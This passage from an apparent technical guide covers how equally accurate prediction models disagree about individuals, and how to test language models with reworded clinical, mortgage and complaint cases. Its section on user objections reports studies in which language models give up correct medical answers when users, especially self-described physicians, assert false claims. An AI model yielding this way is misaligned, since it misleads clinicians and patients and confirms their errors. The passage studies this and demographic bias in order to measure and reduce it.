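The number of disputed predictions found depends heavily on how thoroughly the developer searches. Marx and colleagues measured disagreement on eight American datasets about whether defendants and released prisoners would be rearrested or miss a court date. For each person, they searched for the most accurate weighted formula that reversed the prediction, then checked whether its error rate was within one percentage point of the best formula's. Depending on the dataset, 4% to 53% of people had a disputed prediction. In one dataset of 5,380 people,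 the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy was 17%.

They then refitted the model with ordinary software under different settings, as most developers would. On the same dataset, 1,100 refits gave an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A developer who reports few disagreements after a few dozen refits may not have found the models that disagree.

The exhaustive search can instead overstate disagreement, because it counts a person as disputed even if only one formula out of thousands reverses the prediction, and developers might never have chosen that formula. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) finds that disagreement may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, because many distinct models can still make largely the same predictions. It recommends also estimating how often models drawn independently from the set agree about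 a person. For a clinic or lender, this agreement rate is probably more useful than ambiguity, which gives an upper limit on disagreement.

Figures from criminal justice don't carry over directly to medicine or lending. The formulas in Marx and colleagues' study were wrong about a third of the time, which left a lot of room for their predictions to differ.

In credit, *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) examined nine public datasets with between 1,000 and 251,503 records. The Rashomon ratio, which is the share of candidate models that qualify as equally accurate, ranged from 0.45 to 1. In four datasets every candidate qualified, so a lender could not choose between them on accuracy. The ratio doesn't show how many applicants would get a different decision under another model, so a lender still has to count them.

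*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) tested risk scores in medicine, lending and criminal justice, and found that the amount of disagreement varied considerably depending on whether "equally accurate" meant matching in ranking, calibration or the loss that training minimises. A hospital that acts when predicted risk reaches 10% should compare models that perform equally well at that threshold.

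### Risk estimates from small samples

A developer rarely has a second sample of patients, but can imitate one with the bootstrap. The computer draws patients at random from the original data, returning each one before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear more than once, and about 37% don't appear at all. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) recommends drawing at least 200 such samples, fitting a new model to each, and applying each model to the original patients.

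Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used 500 bootstrap samples to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They used records of 40,830 patients, then repeated the test with only 500 of those patients.

| | 40,830 patients | 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| Ranking of patients (1 is perfect) | 0.80 | 0.82 |
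| Average gap between refitted and original risk | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Refitted risks for a patient originally at 20% | 15% to 25% | About 0% to 80% |

The model from the small sample ranked patients slightly better on its own data, so a developer who checked only the ranking would have found it promising. Ranking performance was also consistent across the refitted models, 95% of which scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

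The range from 0% to 80% exaggerates how often a treatment decision would change. Riley and Collins therefore propose a classification instability index, the share of refitted models that put a patient on the other side of the treatment threshold from the original model. With a threshold of 10%, the index was about 15% to 20% for some patients whose original risk was 20%. In the full dataset, it was small except for patients whose risk was very close to 10%. Measurement error mostly changes recommendations for patients close to the threshold, but a small training sample can change them for patients much further away, where the wrong choice does more harm.

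Models developed with the usual minimum sample size can still give the same person very different risk estimates. In a simulation by Riley and Collins, the standard calculation gave a minimum of 385 patients. With that many, the average risk and the calibration were fairly stable, but individual estimates varied widely. Even with 5,000 patients, a person with a true risk of 50% could get an estimate about ten percentage points too high or too low. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) gives another example, in which a conventional target required 300 patients and the resulting models varied enough that decisions based on a threshold could change.

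### When only the seed changes

Training on more patients reduces the variation that comes from sampling, but retraining on the same patients with a new random seed can also change the result. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured this with five kinds of medical image and four network designs. For each combination, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. The share of cases in which the 50 networks did not all give the same diagnosis ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

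The 50% figure counts a case as unstable even if 49 networks agree and one does not. The team also treated networks as equally good if a statistical test detected no difference between them, and only two of the 1,000 networks failed that test. But accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points within one of the ultrasound groups. A statistical test on too few images can miss a large difference, so some of the disagreement may have come from networks that were worse.

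Models that agree on ordinary test cases can also diverge when conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a development process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random seed in the final stage of training. The copies' performance varied more on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration for each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration for the new one.

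A similar experiment on skin disease gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain for one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), but across four tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in nine. D'Amour and colleagues describe it as exploratory.

They also retrained the kidney failure model that Tomašev and colleagues had built, using records from 703,782 patients. They trained 15 versions, using five seeds for each of three network designs, and the versions had very similar scores on the ordinary test data. They then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell, and the versions differed more from one another. Two versions that differed only in their seed had substantially different numbers of flipped decisions, and most of the flips affected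 different patients or different times. Kidney function varies over the day, so some of the flips may have been reasonable, but that doesn't explain why changing the seed changed which patients were affected.

A robustness test result applies only to the trained copy of the model that was tested. If a vendor retrains its software every year, the hospital needs to repeat the tests every year, even if the design, data source and reported accuracy stay the same.

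### A treatment policy for sepsis

Developers have far more choices to make when software recommends a series of treatments. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward, a number the developer defines. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) tested such a system on records of 7,956 intensive-care patients with sepsis. At each point in a patient's stay, the system recommended one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers changed one part of the design at a time.

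| Change to the design | Effect on recommendations |
|---|---|
| Leave out earlier treatments | Vasopressors at every time point, and high doses of both treatments much more often |
| Four-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks | Vasopressors 40% more often, fluid alone 34% less often |
| Reward based on long-term outcomes | High fluid doses more often; in one version, the maximum dose 40% of the time |
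| Different network to summarise the patient's history | Fluid significantly more often |
| Different seed | Vasopressor doses varied, fluid doses varied little |

Some of these choices have a right answer. Past treatment affects both what doctors do next and how the patient responds, so a system that ignores it will tend to make heavy treatment look better than it is. Lu and colleagues point out that three earlier sepsis systems had left it out. Here the disagreement exposed a design mistake that should be corrected. The choice between the two networks has no such answer, because no medical or statistical knowledge favours either one. That choice even changed the effect of the four-hour blocks, which led to more high vasopressor doses with one network and more high fluid doses with the other.

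The study compares how often each version recommended each treatment overall. Two versions with the same totals could still recommend different treatments for the same patient, so the totals can understate disagreement about individuals. The versions also may not have been equally good. Different seeds gave similar estimated patient outcomes, but the team had to calculate those estimates from old records, using a method it describes as prone to high variance and bias.

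Riley and colleagues think it is usually unnecessary to vary the analyst's choices as well as the sample. That may be reasonable for a risk formula with eight variables, but the sepsis results are a strong argument against it for a system with this many components.

### Averaging, abstaining or choosing one model

A developer who finds disagreement can first try to make the model more accurate, because models that make fewer errors can disagree on fewer cases. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger version of the same network. On retinal scans, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of stable cases rose by about ten percentage points. On X-rays, neither figure changed much, but 5% of the cases switched between stable and unstable. An upgrade that barely changes the overall figures can therefore still make the recommendation arbitrary for patients who previously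 had a stable one.

Averaging the models also often helps. In the loan table, a majority vote of the three models gets eight applicants right instead of seven. But averaging can only remove differences among the models being averaged. Suppose a patient's predicted log-odds vary with an SD of 0.3 because of the seed and, independently, 0.4 because of the training sample. The SD of a single model's prediction is then 0.5. Averaging models from 25 seeds reduces it only to about 0.40, because all 25 learned from the same patients.

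A random forest averages many decision trees, each fitted to a resampled version of the data, but its predictions can still be unstable. Riley and Collins fitted one to data from 752 heart attack patients using the software's default settings, and the risks predicted after refitting differed from the original ones by an average of 4.7 percentage points. Limiting the depth of the trees cut this difference to 1.9 points, the same as for a penalised regression, so the settings mattered more than the averaging. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) instead adds a stability requirement to the fitting of a single model, which is easier to inspect than an average of hundreds.

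The software can also abstain when the models disagree, leaving those cases to a person. Lockfisch and colleagues found that combining models with abstention improved both accuracy and stability. The more agreement the developer requires, the more cases people must review. If all 50 of their networks had to agree, doctors would review 1.2% of cases in the best group and half of the cases in the worst. In the loan table, the lender would send five of ten applicants to a loan officer, and the models would be right about four of the remaining five. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how well the loan officer handles the other five, which testing the models doesn't measure.

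Abstention may also burden some groups more than others. In one of Marx and colleagues' datasets, 72.9% of African-Americans had a disputed prediction, compared with 37.2% of white people. If a lender's models showed a similar pattern, one group of customers would have to wait for manual review about twice as often as the other.

If the developer keeps one model, a second criterion such as fairness may help to choose it, but several models may still qualify. Marx and colleagues tried this and still had 102 models that were nearly as good on both criteria. They argue that developers should report the disagreement alongside the error rate and give the people affected a say. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) argues that an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. The share of refitted models that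 support the recommendation in a particular case would be more useful to that applicant, or to a doctor treating one patient, than an overall ambiguity of 20%.

Marx and colleagues also suggest giving the favourable decision to people on whom the models disagree. In the loan table, that means approving anyone whom at least one model would approve, which adds applicants 3 and 6 to the original model's approvals. Applicant 3 repays and applicant 6 defaults. If a repaid loan earns 800 and a default costs 6,000, as in the earlier loan example, the lender loses 5,200 on the pair. A lender might accept that loss for the sake of fairness, but it should calculate the figure first. In medicine the rule often can't be applied, because neither treating nor withholding treatment is the favourable option for every patient.

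For most uses, abstaining seems the best of these responses when the models disagree on few cases and a qualified person has time to review them. If the models disagree on half the cases, the developer needs better data or a better model before anyone uses the software.

### Mistakes that all the models share

All three models refuse applicant 10, who repaid. Suppose the credit file contains a default that belongs to someone else with the same name. Every model trained on such files learns to refuse people with a recorded default, so a new seed or a majority vote won't help this applicant. Abstaining when models disagree won't help either, because they all agree. Lockfisch and colleagues also found some images that all 50 networks got wrong in the same way.

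Resampling doesn't reveal flaws in the original data, because each bootstrap sample copies them. If somebody has reversed the outcome column, or if doctors gave a drug mainly to healthier patients, the refitted models will tend to give the same wrong advice. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so any model that made full use of those data would learn to rely on them. A better test is to erase the ink from the images and see whether the diagnosis changes, or to try the model at a clinic that doesn't mark moles.

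Reviewing only disputed cases can make shared mistakes harder to find. If a lender sends only disputed applications to a loan officer, nobody will open applicant 10's file. The lender should also have someone check a random sample of undisputed applications against the original documents. The rule of three gives the number of files to check.

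## Testing language models with reworded cases

A language model's recommendation on a written case can change when the case is reworded. It can also change from one run to the next on the same text, unlike the result of a fixed risk formula. A tester has to distinguish these two kinds of change and check that the rewording has not altered the facts.

A tester can raise a blood pressure reading by a known amount, such as 8 mmHg, but no scale measures the distance between two wordings, such as "chest pain" and "crushing chest pain". The tester therefore has no range to cover and no point to search for where the recommendation changes. The two phrases may also describe different cases. Crushing pain is a typical sign of a heart attack, so a model that recommends an ambulance only for the patient with crushing pain may be right.

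Accidental changes of this kind get into published tests. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase an exam question about a newborn, with instructions to keep every clinical detail. The original mentioned a very small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. One rewrite reduced the first two to "distinct facial features", and the tested model's diagnosis changed. It stayed the same for the other two rewrites, which both mentioned the cleft palate. The study's stability score counts the changed answer as a failure, although a doctor might also have reached a different diagnosis without those clues.

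A sound test of rewording has four steps:

1. Write two or more versions of each case that differ only in wording, or in a detail that should not matter.
2. Have experts confirm that the versions call for the same decision, without showing them the model's answers.
3. Run the unchanged case several times.
4. Compare how often the recommendation differs between versions with how often it differs between runs of the same version.

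This is an invariance test with two extra safeguards, and the rule for choosing the number of cases is the same as before.

### Writing and checking the pairs

Most researchers have a language model write the reworded cases because they need thousands of them. For example, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a set of 800 medical texts for comparing models with human readers, used a one-sentence request to swap the patient's gender, "making no other changes".

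Language models don't always preserve the facts when told to reword a case without changing them. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite complaints that Americans had sent to a government agency about banks and lenders. Each complaint was rewritten in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education, wealth and locations, and the models were told to preserve every fact. Two other language models then compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals. One flagged a change that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of the rewrites, and the other did so in 11.7%. Both caught at least 98% of edits that deliberately altered the facts, so they could detect large changes. But they rarely flagged the same rewrites. At least one of them flagged 13.2%, while both flagged only 1.8%. An automatic check can therefore help to choose rewrites for an expert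 to read, but it is a poor substitute for expert review.

Experts can check a pair of case versions in two ways. One expert can compare the versions side by side, which is the best way to catch a lost or altered fact. Or different experts can each read one version and decide what they would do. This shows whether practitioners would act differently on the two versions, but two experts may disagree even about the same text.

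The model used to reword the cases can also affect the results. For one of the systems that Priest tested, about 47% of the variation between versions of the same complaint was due to which of two models had rewritten it. Only 1.6% was due to effects of the complainant's apparent background that appeared in both sets of rewrites. A tester who uses only one rewriting model may measure that model's habits, so it is better to use two, or to have people write some of the versions.

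### Repeating the unchanged case

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same case can get different recommendations on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are.

Suppose a model recommends a statin for a patient in 95% of runs and no statin in the other 5%. Two runs disagree if the first gives the common answer and the second the rare one, or the other way round:

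2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

A tester who runs the original and the rewrite once each will therefore see a flip in 9.5% of such cases even if the wording has no effect.

To find the effect of the wording, let a be the share of runs in which the model recommends no statin for the original, and b the share for the rewrite. A run of the original and a run of the rewrite disagree with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Two runs of the same version disagree with an average probability of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

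(a − b)²

Squaring makes moderate effects look very small. If the rewrite raises the share of runs without a statin from 5% to 15%, the two versions disagree in 18.5% of pairs, while identical versions disagree in 17.5% on average. The wording adds only one percentage point to the flip rate, although three times as many runs now give the rare answer. The tester should therefore report the change in each share as well as the flip rates. An average increase of one point could also mean that the rewrite completely reverses the recommendation in one case in 100 and does not change the others. Only repeated runs of each case can distinguish this from a moderate effect across many cases.

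Some researchers run each version three times and keep the majority answer. In the example, the rare answer then wins only 0.7% of the time, and two majority answers for the same text differ 1.4% of the time. This is a fair test of a product that also uses majority voting, but it makes hospital software that runs the model only once look more consistent than it is.

Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model choose the most likely word each time, may not remove the variation. When Priest reran identical complaints through GPT-4o-mini at that setting, 2.8% of the decisions differed from the earlier ones.

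When answers are long, the tester also has to decide what counts as a changed recommendation. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) had three models write exercise programmes repeatedly for the same patients. GPT-4.1 never produced the same text twice in 120 runs, yet its programmes were the most similar in meaning, with an average similarity score of 0.955. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced only 33 different texts, but nearly a third of its programmes for clinical patients did not state the intensity of strength exercises in a form the researchers could classify. A tester should extract the drug, dose or decision from each answer before comparing them, and count unclear answers separately.

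### A triage test with ten physicians

In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with ten physicians on triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. They started with 1,954 cases from an online medical forum, messages from cancer patients, and teaching and exam material. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender. It also rewrote the forum and cancer cases to make the patient sound more emotive or more uncertain. The originals and rewrites made 6,232 scenarios in total.

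The emotive rewrites were mild. The instructions specified words such as "really" and "very", and ruled out capital letters and labels such as "URGENT". For each scenario, the models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Each model answered each question three times, and the team kept the majority answer.

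The physicians read 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case. Their majority answer on the original case counted as correct for all its versions.

On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and individual clinicians 90.5%. This comparison slightly favours the clinicians, because their own votes helped decide the correct answers. With emotive wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. Clinicians' accuracy fell by about five points on the same two groups of cases. Part of the clinicians' fall may come from the scoring, because their votes on the rewrites did not affect the correct answers. Some rewrites may also have changed the clinicians' view of the patient.

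The team therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same for the original and the rewrite. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the four kinds of rewrite.

| | Accuracy on original cases | Change where physicians' majority held steady |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 90.5% | +0.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 points |
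| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 points |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 points |

The doctors' figure is weak evidence that doctors ignore tone and gender, because the team chose these cases for having stable answers from doctors. In the full set, the doctors' majority answer changed in 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the question and the rewrite. Nobody gave the same text to a second panel, so the study can't show how many of those changes came from the wording rather than from a different group of doctors.

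Two panels had reached the same decision about each of these patients, yet GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the cases were reworded in uncertain language. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse.

MedGemma's small loss is not a reason to recommend it, because even on the original wording it scored lower on all three questions than a program that always gave the more common answer to each. Such a program would have scored between 83.8% and 85.5%, and would never have changed its answer when the cases were reworded.

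Two examples show flips in opposite directions. One patient blamed stomach pain on a spicy lunch. When the rewrite made the patient less sure of that explanation, all five models switched to recommending a test or referral. Another patient reported difficulty swallowing for a week. The uncertain version changed this to "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect of treatment, and four models stopped recommending a visit or a test. "Some difficulty" might suggest a milder problem, but the majority of physicians recommended a visit and a test for both versions.

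Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that no patient wrote the rewrites, and that two texts aren't necessarily clinically equivalent just because doctors give the same yes-or-no answer to both. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites and was also one of the models tested.

The study reports accuracy instead of how often answers flipped, so answers that became correct after rewording offset those that became wrong. It also doesn't report how often a model gave different answers to the same text. Most of the models ran at a temperature of 0.1, so that rate was probably low, but a hospital would have to measure it at the settings it uses.

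### Newer models

All five models in the triage study are well behind the best of 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested two newer models with questions about bird flu. Their answers stayed very similar in meaning over 30 runs of each prompt and across five rewordings of each question. GPT-5's answers to different rewordings were usually more alike than its repeated answers to the same prompt.

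That is encouraging for public health information, but treatment decisions are a harder test. The questions came from the public, and none involved choosing a treatment for a particular patient. Similarity in meaning is also a loose measure of whether two answers reach the same decision, since long answers can match on almost everything except whether to start a drug.

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that in emergency triage, language models were more robust than conventional machine learning to missing data and to patients unlike those in the training data. A hospital that switched to a language model for that reason would still need to test how the model responds to changes in wording.

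### Altered answer options

A tester can also keep the case the same and change the answer choices. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the answer should choose the new option, because nothing about the patient has changed. A clinician checked each altered question, and 68 went into the test.

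All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. Bedi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns instead of reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that choosing "none of the others" means rejecting every named option, and a model may favour a named diagnosis that is partly right, as students sometimes do. The sample is also small, so the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss is wide, from 2.7 to 18.9 points. The result matters most for software that offers options from a fixed list, such as the drugs a hospital stocks. Such software should report when the right drug is missing from the list, which a tester can check by removing that drug.

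### Changing who the patient is

The same procedure can test whether a recommendation depends on a patient's race, income or housing. Step 2 is harder here because some of these details are relevant to care. Doctors might reasonably keep a homeless patient in hospital longer after an operation, for example, but homelessness would not justify a different reading of the same heart trace. Before the test, the experts have to decide which details are relevant to each question.

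Early studies often left out repeated runs of the same wording. In 2023, *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* tested two chatbots on 19 cases, changing the patient's gender, race and social status. In one case, a chatbot suggested coronary artery disease for Black men, white men and white women, but not for Black women, Hispanic men or Hispanic women. The study kept only the first response to each version. If a chatbot suggests a diagnosis 95% of the time, its responses to six identical copies of a case will differ with probability 1 − 0.95⁶ − 0.05⁶, or about 26%. A pattern in a single case could therefore easily be due to chance.

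Larger studies can average out much of this noise. Omar and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts, and collected 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, which summarises the study, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. Random variation between runs would not produce differences for the same groups in all nine models.

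In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested the newer GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases, 32 labels and a control version without a label. They found no improvement over GPT-4o, and GPT-5 seemed worse on several measures. The control version shows which label changed the recommendation. A gap between rich and poor patients could mean that the model recommends extra scans for the rich or withholds them from the poor, and a hospital would need a different remedy for each.

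The differences also vary by model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one of them, Qwen, recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication.

Such labels may have more influence when the model has less clinical information. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms and history alone and one that added test results and examination findings. It varied race, sex and barriers to care within each version, so a tester can compare a label's influence with and without the added findings.

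### Mortgages, complaints and investment advice

American guidance on banks' models leaves out generative AI, so lenders have few official instructions for these tests. Researchers have mostly borrowed the method of older hiring studies, in which employers received pairs of job applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gave language models mortgage applications with identical finances and a label that described the applicant as white or Black. The models either made an approval decision or set an interest rate. The study counts any difference in the rate as a discrepancy, so a gap of 0.01 percentage points counts the same as a gap of one point. A lender should therefore also look at the size of the gaps. Few real applications would give the model a race label, so using names to signal race is a more realistic test.

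*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested a model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same credit score, income and loan, but one had a name more common among Black Americans and the other a name more common among white Americans. The model's decisions were fair, but the researchers found evidence of bias in its internal workings, which a comparison of decisions would miss. Fair results also depend on the choice of applicants. The researchers drew incomes at random from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million. Someone who earns $40,000 and asks for $1 million should be refused under any name, so pairs like that can't show whether a name changes the decision. A lender running this test should include plenty of applicants near its own approval threshold. According to Priest, other audits of underwriting by language models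 have found disparities between otherwise identical applicants.

In the complaints study, three systems decided whether each customer should get no action, a non-monetary remedy or money. For the main test, each of the two rewriting models rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles. Complaints in styles typical of older, college-educated and better-off writers did slightly better, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point.

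For individual customers, the results were less reassuring. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of cases, and two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time. The second figure is low mainly because most complaints get no money in any version. In half of the mismatched pairs, or 1.9% of all pairs, the first version gets money and the second does not. Dividing 1.9% by 8.6% gives about a 22% chance that a complaint awarded money in one style would get none in another.

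For GPT-5-mini, a newer model, the figures were 11.4% and 6.3%, which gives a chance of about 28%. The two models decided on different sets of rewrites, so this doesn't show that the newer one is less stable. Some of the disagreement is run-to-run variation. The 2.8% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions that changed on identical text includes switches between no action and a non-monetary remedy, so it can't be subtracted directly from the 3.8%. Isolating the effect of wording requires counting the same kind of flip in both tests.

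The systems' stability was not merely a result of ignoring the text. The researcher also had a model edit complaints to add a documented bank error or to present the problem as the customer's own mistake. The share of complaints for which GPT-4o-mini awarded money was 91.5 percentage points higher with the bank error than with the customer's mistake.

One possible remedy is to rewrite every complaint in the same plain style before the model decides. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its wealth gap by 87%, but did not clearly make individual decisions more stable. A majority vote over three standard styles reduced the disagreement about money only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. In one of the other systems, a single standard style reversed the age and education gaps, so styles typical of younger and less educated writers did better.

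*What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit that varied the names in requests for advice, discusses the hypothetical case of a model that gives racial minorities more conservative investment advice. A tester could check for this by changing only a saver's name, keeping age, wealth and plans the same, and comparing the share of savings the model would put into stocks. Emotive wording is harder to test because it can be relevant to investment advice. A patient's tone should usually make no difference to triage, but a saver who writes "I'd be sick if I lost any of this" is describing a low tolerance for risk, and experts should expect the model to give more cautious advice.

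### When the user objects

A clinician or customer who gets an unwelcome answer can argue with the model. The model may then adopt the user's view even when that view is wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models accept false medical claims, using 500 medical questions, five models that anyone can download and run, and 1.2 million trials. In half of the conditions, the model first answered the question, and the team kept only the trials with a correct answer. The user then contradicted that answer with a false claim, which a physician had checked in advance. The models abandoned their correct answer in 7.0% of these trials, ranging from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. When the false claim was in the first message, the models endorsed it in only 2.5% of trials.

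False claims made after the model had answered succeeded most often when the user offered no evidence, at 8.7%, compared with 6.6% when the user cited an invented article and 5.7% when the user cited invented guidelines. The model's written reasoning suggests that it scrutinised the fake evidence more closely at that stage. Users who presented themselves as physicians succeeded 9.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for laypeople. This is a problem for software used mainly by doctors, because the model is more likely to confirm their mistakes. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the success rate only slightly, from 7.8% to 6.3%.

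The choice of questions affected the results more than the choice of model. The odds of this failure were about 16 times as high for an especially prone question as for an average one, and 5.6 times as high for an especially prone model as for an average one. A vendor could therefore get a low failure rate by choosing easy questions. GPT-OSS-120B judged the answers, including its own, but its judgements agreed well with those of two human raters on a sample of 480 trials.

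The questions came from health information on government websites and were not about treatment decisions for individual patients. A patient's claims can also change a model's diagnosis. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the model Gemma-3-27B had the right diagnosis until the patient claimed to have "Vorliera syndrome", which does not exist. After one exchange, the invented syndrome was the model's leading diagnosis.

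Every condition that Ping and colleagues tested included a false claim, so their results don't show how often a model would change its answer if the user only asked it to think again. A neutral request like that is equivalent to repeating the unchanged case, and a hospital or lender should add it to the test.

The test also needs correct objections. In an invented lending case, the model recommends refusing a loan. If the loan officer replies that the applicant seems reliable, the recommendation should stay the same. If the officer replies that the file counts one debt twice, the model should recalculate and may have to recommend approval. Without correct objections, a developer could get a perfect result by training the model to ignore everything the officer says.

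## What-if testing by clinicians, lenders and customers

Users can test a language model's recommendation before acting on it by arguing with the model. Software that calculates a score usually allows what-if testing, in which the user changes an input, such as a blood pressure or an income, and sees the new score and recommendation. The user knows the patient or applicant better than a software tester does, but rarely decides in advance what ranges to test or what counts as a pass, and may be hoping for a particular answer.

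### What the user sees and does

The simplest interface has a slider for each input. The 60-year-old patient from the earlier examples has a risk of 10.9%, and the software recommends treatment at 10% or more. If the doctor drags the blood pressure slider from 140 to 130 mmHg, the risk falls to 9.1% and the software no longer recommends treatment. Other interfaces let the user edit a copy of the whole record, and some run a flip-point search and suggest the smallest change that would give a different result.

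Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues describe an early general design for what-if testing in *The What-If Tool* (2019). A user can edit a case directly or ask for a counterfactual example, a similar case for which the model gives a different result. They report that the tool helped people find serious bugs that had long gone unnoticed. They built it for people who work on machine-learning models, and wrote that a particularly important next step was to make it usable with less expertise.

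Clinicians need edits that make medical sense. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes an editor for a heart trace that shows a single beat. The user can amplify, dampen, stretch or compress all or part of the trace, four operations that the researchers chose with a cardiologist's help. The new classification appears below the old one. A doctor who suspects that the classification depends on the beat being narrow can stretch the beat and see whether the classification changes.

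*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard on which users can change values such as blood sugar and see how the predicted risk changes. The dashboard also lists ways to lower the risk. An unrestricted search might produce suggestions such as becoming 30 years younger, so the team allowed only changes to things a patient can control. The dashboard labels each suggestion easy or difficult. A change of up to 10% in a measurement counts as easy, so a person who weighs 100 kg could see the loss of 10 kg labelled easy.

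Credit-score simulators let customers run similar tests. The customer picks an event, such as paying off a card or missing a payment, and sees an estimated new score. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the simulator translates the event into changed inputs. The lender may use a different score from the one shown.

### A direct test of editing

Suresh and colleagues tested the effect of editing separately from the rest of the interface. They asked 11 physicians and three medical students to each classify heartbeats with a model's help, 12 on each of three interfaces. The model was wrong about four of each 12. One interface highlighted the parts of the trace that mattered most to the prediction. Another showed the 50 most similar heartbeats from the training data, and the third showed similar heartbeats and included the editor.

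| Interface | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts | 64% | 73% |
| Similar heartbeats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar heartbeats and editor | 67% | 50% |

With the highlighted parts, people agreed with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Seven of the 14 participants leaned towards the correct answer, then persuaded themselves that the model's wrong one was right. The similar heartbeats reduced this problem, but adding the editor made almost no difference. Out of 56 chances to agree with a wrong prediction on each interface, participants did so about 27 times without the editor and 28 times with it.

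A study this small could miss a modest benefit or harm. Everyone used the editor last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. Lower agreement with wrong predictions doesn't mean people found the right answer, because they often asked for more information about the patient instead of committing to one.

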